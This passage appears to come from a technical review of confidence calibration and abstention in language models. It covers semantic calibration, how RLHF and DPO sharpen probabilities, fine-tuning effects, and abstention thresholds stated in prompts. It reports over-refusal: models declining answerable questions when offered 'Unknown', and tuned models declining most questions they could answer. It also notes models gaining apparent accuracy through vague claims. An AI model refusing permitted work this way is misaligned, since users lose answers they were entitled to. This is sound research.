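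The method worked poorly in other settings. With GPT-3, the best AUROC was 0.517, although Ren and colleagues could not test "none of the above" because the interface returned only the five most likely tokens. On summaries of Reddit posts, every score had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.56, and the combined score (0.521) did slightly worse than the length-normalised probability (0.532). Grading errors may explain part of this, since the grading model's scores matched human ratings only 71% of the time. Self-evaluation also requires one or two rounds of inference beyond those used to generate the four samples.

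### When calibration over meanings comes from pretraining

Sampling can also produce a confidence meant as a probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence in that answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70. If the model is calibrated in this sense, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

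Nobody trains base models to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason why they could be anyway. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most probable meaning a probability of 0.70, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning until they total 0.60 would cut the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimises log loss, so it should already have made such improvements if they were easy to learn.

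Whether free-text answers are easy to calibrate depends on what the model can predict before it starts to write. A language model can only change the probability of an answer by changing the probabilities of single tokens, starting with the first. An answer that begins with "The" or "It's" could still name any city. To make "Paris" less likely overall, the model needs an estimate of how often each beginning would lead to "Paris". It needs to know only the distribution of its own answers, not which answer is right.

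Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They also proved that the adjustments require little extra computation if the model can predict its own distribution of meanings as it writes. The argument also assumes that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, which has some theoretical support from earlier work.

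The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. This prediction does not extend to models trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods, which do not minimise log loss. It also does not extend to models that write out a chain of reasoning first, because they often cannot predict their final answer at the start.

More than 650 experiments gave largely consistent results across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and model size made no clear difference. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through preference training.

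On mathematical problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of the chains of reasoning reached it. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, the model's confidence is only 0.60 even though its most common answer is correct. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, although those answers were much less accurate.

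Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict from the question alone which final answers each model would give. The models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. This is a correlation on one dataset of school mathematics, but it supports the mechanism more directly than the comparison between base and chat models, which differ in many other ways.

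This kind of calibration applies only to the most common answer, so the system has to return that answer rather than the first one it sampled. Drawing fifty samples per question takes a lot of compute, and a measured share of 0.70 is still uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. The theory assumes that questions resemble the pretraining data, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where human misconceptions make the wrong answers likely.

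### Answers with many claims

If a biography contains 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. A system that abstained when its confidence in the whole text was below 0.5 would withhold the biography, although about 18 of its claims are true. A single confidence score also doesn't show the reader which claims are likely to be wrong.

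Band and colleagues call a model calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated answers to related questions. This definition doesn't require one correct answer for the whole text. To train for it, they took a trivia question, asked the model for a paragraph on the topic, and had a second model, standing in for the reader, forecast the answer from the paragraph alone. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that this simulated reader gave to the right answer. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest when the paragraph's wording leads the reader to accurate probabilities.

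They then tested the model on biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on. Another language model split each biography into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and turned phrases such as "I believe" into numbers. The model's confidence was better calibrated than that of versions tuned only for factual accuracy. In a paragraph on the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, for example, it gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and called his birthplace uncertain. Its claims were also more often true, but Band and colleagues attribute part of this to vagueness. A model can raise its accuracy by writing that someone "made significant contributions" and leaving out the dates.

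In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model first write a list of separate claims, each with a numerical confidence. The system drops claims whose confidence is below a threshold and writes the final answer from the rest, so it can abstain on a person's date of birth and still give their profession.

They trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages, because a single reward for both led the model to give high confidence to everything as its claims improved. For the confidence stage, they made pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and trained the model to prefer the better-calibrated one. In the accuracy stage, each true claim earned 0.4 points and each false one cost 0.6, while the training signal skipped the tokens that state the confidence. A claim with probability p of being true then has an expected reward of

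0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6

so making it pays only if p is above 0.6. This is Chow's rule applied to single claims.

The results were mixed for calibration:

| Test | Model | Accuracy of claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Original | – | 0.162 | 0.541 |
| FactBench | Trained | – | 0.136 | 0.667 |
| Biographies | Original | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Biographies | Trained | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

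On FactBench, a set of varied factual requests, the confidences improved on both measures. On biographies, far more of the claims were true after training, but the ECE was worse than the original model's. It had risen to 0.438 after the earlier stages, and the confidence stage reduced it to 0.195. A threshold tuned on labelled claims would separate true biographical claims from false ones about as well as before training, but the stated confidences would be less accurate if read as probabilities.

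## What chat-model training changed

Free text made a model's confidence harder to define. Post-training then changed the probabilities that researchers had used to compute it.

OpenAI presented InstructGPT in early 2022 and released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. To build such a model, people first write example responses for a base model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's responses to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses with higher predicted rankings. Researchers call the last two steps reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

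Most of the methods described so far are older than these two models. Temperature scaling of deep networks dates from 2017, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers from 2019, and the calibration studies of BERT and UnifiedQA from 2020. Lin and colleagues' work on stated confidence and Kadavath and colleagues' work on P(IK) appeared between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but both groups mainly studied models without preference training. The early methods took four things for granted:

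- The model does one task. An engineer could fit a temperature on held-out questions similar to those the model would receive in use. People ask a chat model about law, cooking and computer code, and no held-out set covers all of that.
- The format of the answer is known in advance, as a class, a letter or a span of text.
- The engineer can read the model's probabilities. Some commercial services return only text, or only the few most likely tokens.
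- Nobody trains the model again afterwards to please its users. Calibration was usually the last step before use, so nothing could undo it.

By 2022, some methods no longer had all four requirements. Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities after training, and P(True) can score an answer in any format. But later preference training could still change both measures.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

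Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%. Pretraining minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose reinforcement learning pays one point for each right answer. If the model answers A with probability π, its expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

which is highest at π = 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Accuracy improves as well, from 52% when the model sampled its answers to 60%.

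Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the standard penalty, the best probability for answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting probability, r is the average reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds of A against B rise from 1.5 to about 11. The table adds a second group of questions, in which A is right 90% of the time:

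| How often A is right | Starting probability | After training on rewards | After dividing the logits by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.88 |

Training makes the model overconfident in both groups but keeps them in the right order, so one temperature repairs most of the damage.

This repair works because the reward in the example depends only on correctness. RLHF rewards the answers people prefer, and people may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 finding that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are right. If training makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one, changing the temperature cannot reverse their order.

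Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, of which people preferred one. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that it does use a form of log loss, but to predict preferences:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(ratio of the preferred response / ratio of the other))

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and each ratio is the response's current probability divided by its starting probability. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons and the model starts with equal probabilities for both. The loss is lowest when σ returns 0.6. With β = 0.1, this requires the odds of A to grow 58-fold, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.98. The trained model predicts people's preferences correctly but is far too confident in A.

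### The first measurements

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment on an RLHF version of their model. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. An earlier study of gender bias had similarly found that RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

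OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says post-training made GPT-4 more factual. It also documents that RLHF harmed the model's calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers true more often while making the probabilities attached to its answers less accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine more recent model reports, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the recent evidence comes from open models, because outsiders can compare versions of these models from before and after each stage of training.

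Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect of preference training on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four open training recipes. On 500 multiple-choice questions, preference training raised overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by only half a point. After Moon fitted a temperature to each version, the remaining changes were small, between −0.015 and +0.006 in ECE and between −0.016 and +0.007 in AUROC. Preference training had mostly sharpened these models' probabilities, so the 2022 repair of fitting a temperature still worked, at least for lettered options.

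### Instruction tuning and the chat template

A chat model normally receives its input in a template, a fixed layout that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. To find out whether the template or the training causes the overconfidence, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on MMLU. Each model appeared as a base model, as an instruction-tuned model without the template, and as the same tuned model with it. These are some of the calibration errors:

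| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of all six | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning added 13.1 points to the average error, and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but the figures fit the chosen answer only. A model that was right 58% of the time and always fully confident, which roughly describes the tuned Gemma 3 4B, would have an error of 0.42 on its chosen answers and 0.21 over all options.)

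The "tuned" models had gone through their developers' whole post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imitating example responses from the effect of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, described earlier, suggests that the preference step, DPO in that case, was responsible.

The researchers then showed the models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it was in the assistant's message. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". To correct this without retraining, the researchers propose moving the model's answer into the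 user's message before asking about it.

Putting the answer in the user's message lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But the test covered all four options of each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. On such a test, almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

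### When fine-tuning repairs confidence and when it harms it

Xie and colleagues tried to restore calibration by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained three versions on the same data, one each with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same question. The tests covered four classification tasks and three in which the model wrote an answer. For classification, the confidence was the chosen label's probability, normalised over the candidate labels. For written answers, it was a version of P(True) with the options "Yes" and "No".

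| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking. Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell with both methods, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which stayed just as high. This could explain most of GRPO's 2.8-point drop in ECE, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points. It could explain a smaller share of DPO's 4.6-point drop, since accuracy rose by only 3.1 points.

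Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents for a trivia question whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model's confidences were mostly near 0 or 1, which made the threshold almost useless. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a look-up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain that came from always looking them up.

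*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reported less encouraging results from six models, tested before and after supervised fine-tuning on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, with 12 confidence scores for each. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse after fine-tuning, 43 of them significantly, and 104 got better, 47 significantly. In one example, a model's answer before fine-tuning was that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, its answer was that lightning can't, with a confidence of 0.70.

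The study calls this a change in calibration, but the prediction-rejection ratio it uses measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than random. The near-even split also looks partly like an artefact. For BART, a small text model, the reported change on SQuAD was +0.626 for average token probability and −0.638 for average token entropy. In all 18 pairs of model and task, the two changes are similar in size and opposite in sign. High entropy means low confidence, so one would expect this pattern if the entropy scores were not reversed before ranking. By average token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking in 13 of the 18 cases, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

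Some of the untuned models were not yet doing the task, which also weakens the comparison with them. Between the first and last passes through the training data, 110 of the 216 combinations got worse, but only two significantly. The ratio could still fall by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, so an engineer has to check the final model's confidence rather than rely on an earlier measurement.

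Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect also depends on when one reads the confidence. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained three versions on the same mathematical problems. One imitated correct solutions by a larger model, and one received rewards for right answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the larger model supplies target probabilities for text that the smaller one has written. As the confidence score, they measured how concentrated the probabilities for the next token were. These are averages over four benchmarks:

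| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before the reinforcement-learning model began to reason, its confidence ranked problems in the wrong order. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.68, so the score did contain information. The same model's confidence, averaged over a finished solution, helped pick out correct answers, while the confidence of the other two trained versions made the vote worse. The contrast is large, though two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

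These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because log loss calibrates a model only for the predictions it is trained to make. Xie and colleagues trained their model on the labels and yes-or-no questions from which they later read its confidence, and tested it on the same seven tasks. The models in *Confident in a Confidence Score* learned to predict the words of reference answers, and those in Li and colleagues' experiment learned to predict another model's reasoning. A model can predict such words well and still have no reliable estimate of whether its own answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore most likely to repair confidence if the training examples include the judgement that the engineer will use as the confidence score.

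The source of the training answers matters too. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered its accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct solutions that it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%.

### Training on "I don't know"

Another approach teaches the model to decline in words. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, has a model answer training questions and compares its answers with the reference answers. It then fine-tunes the model to express certainty on the questions it got right and uncertainty on the others. Related methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong. These methods use ordinary fine-tuning on prepared replies, whereas SelectLLM builds the trade-off between risk and coverage into the training objective.

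Such training sets a threshold that nobody chose. Suppose a model gets 40% of a group of questions right but can't tell which ones. "I don't know" is then the training reply for the other 60%, and training with log loss leads the model to give that reply a probability of 0.6 on every question in the group. If the system always returns the most likely reply, it declines them all, including those the model would have got right. This is correct under Chow's rule if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but it is too cautious for a user who would accept a 40% chance of success.

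Over-refusal occurs when a model declines questions that it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, induced it in three commercial models, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Every question had a definite answer, but when the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and accuracy over all questions fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. One model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

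Without the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined, and Ling and colleagues conclude that abstention reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer. But guessing between true and false is right half the time, so a model that knew the answers to only a third of these questions and guessed the rest would also get about two thirds right.

The abstentions were also far from random. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy was 91% on the questions the models still answered, compared with 79% on all questions before "Unknown" was an option. Offering "Unknown" therefore lowers the total score if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 1.35 times the credit for a right answer, and raises it if the penalty is larger. The better objection is that nobody had told the models the penalty for a mistake, and that the mere presence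 of a third option determined how often they abstained. Adding "Unknown" changed little on multiple-choice questions with four options.

Ling and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Google's Gemma models and traced the effect to instruction tuning. The effect was weaker in larger models and stronger on harder problems.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, keeps the stated confidence and changes the reward. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence c. The reward, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* gives it, is

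z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term pays for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² grows with p, the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability. If log loss replaced the Brier score, the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with p = 0.2 and a stated confidence of 0.2 would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0.

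The theory assumes that training explores enough values of c. Before reinforcement learning, three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to math problems, even though many of the answers were wrong. During RLCR training, the ECE of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

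Confidence values that the model rarely states are hard to learn, because the push on each value is proportional to how often the model samples it. Suppose a model's answers to a question are right 30% of the time, but it states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. Stating 0.30 gets a much better reward, but the push towards it is only 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

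The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence targets before reinforcement learning. Each target is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the score of the particular response, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the targets still average 0.6 over many responses. After this fine-tuning, five kinds of confidence-aware reinforcement learning gave better calibration and ranking over 16 benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

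### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Even with accurate confidence estimates, when a model should abstain depends on how cautious its user wants it to be. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests state the threshold in the prompt. In the version that Moon examined, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t points, so answering gives a higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This is Chow's rule with an adjustable reward for abstaining. In Kalai and colleagues' trial, four leading models abstained more as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored lower than a system that always abstains.

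Moon tested the idea on 12 versions of open models, made up of three post-training stages from each of four recipes. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts included an extra line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
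| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had little effect, and without the line abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. Some models also declined questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions. A model applying the rule consistently would not do this unless the threshold itself changed its estimate.

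High abstention alone is poor evidence that a model follows the rule. With the extra line, the models abstained on nearly every question, as if their chance of being right were below 50%. OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, although it got 32% of those questions right when it had to answer.

Moon also tested the models without requiring them to estimate anything, by showing each one its own answer, telling it the probability that the answer was right and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Two somewhat larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31. But when these two had to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

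The tests cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a stated threshold more closely. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstain more as the threshold in the prompt rises, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Moon then tried to train the missing behaviour into OLMo 3. Each training example stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 and had the model answer only if its estimated chance of being correct was higher. The trained model answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a less strict threshold that was not in the training data. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and it declined about 95% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with an estimated chance above 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered from 1% to over 90%. Training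 on four thresholds instead of two made the share answered fall steadily as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence still undid the abstention.

The older arrangement, with the threshold outside the model, avoids some of these problems. Moon had each model answer every question, computed P(True), corrected it with labelled examples and returned the answer only if the result exceeded t. A higher threshold can then never lead to more answers, because a program makes the comparison. The table compares this with the extra line in the prompt. The score is the gain over always abstaining, averaged over the 12 models:

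| t | Answered, extra line | Answered, external threshold | Score, extra line | Score, external threshold | Score, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mostly because it let the models answer more questions. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance. Even at 0.5, the system gained well under half of what perfect selection of the same answers would have gained.

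These results also depend on having labels from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the system answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and did worse than always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious but still beat the extra line at t = 0.5. As with the temperatures from 2020, a correction fitted on one set of questions can leave the model overconfident or too cautious on another.

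The correction needed little data for questions similar to the labelled ones. Moon measured this on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, where a right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −3. Uncorrected P(True) scored −0.887 per question. Correction raised this to −0.042 with 100 labelled questions, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with all 2,540.
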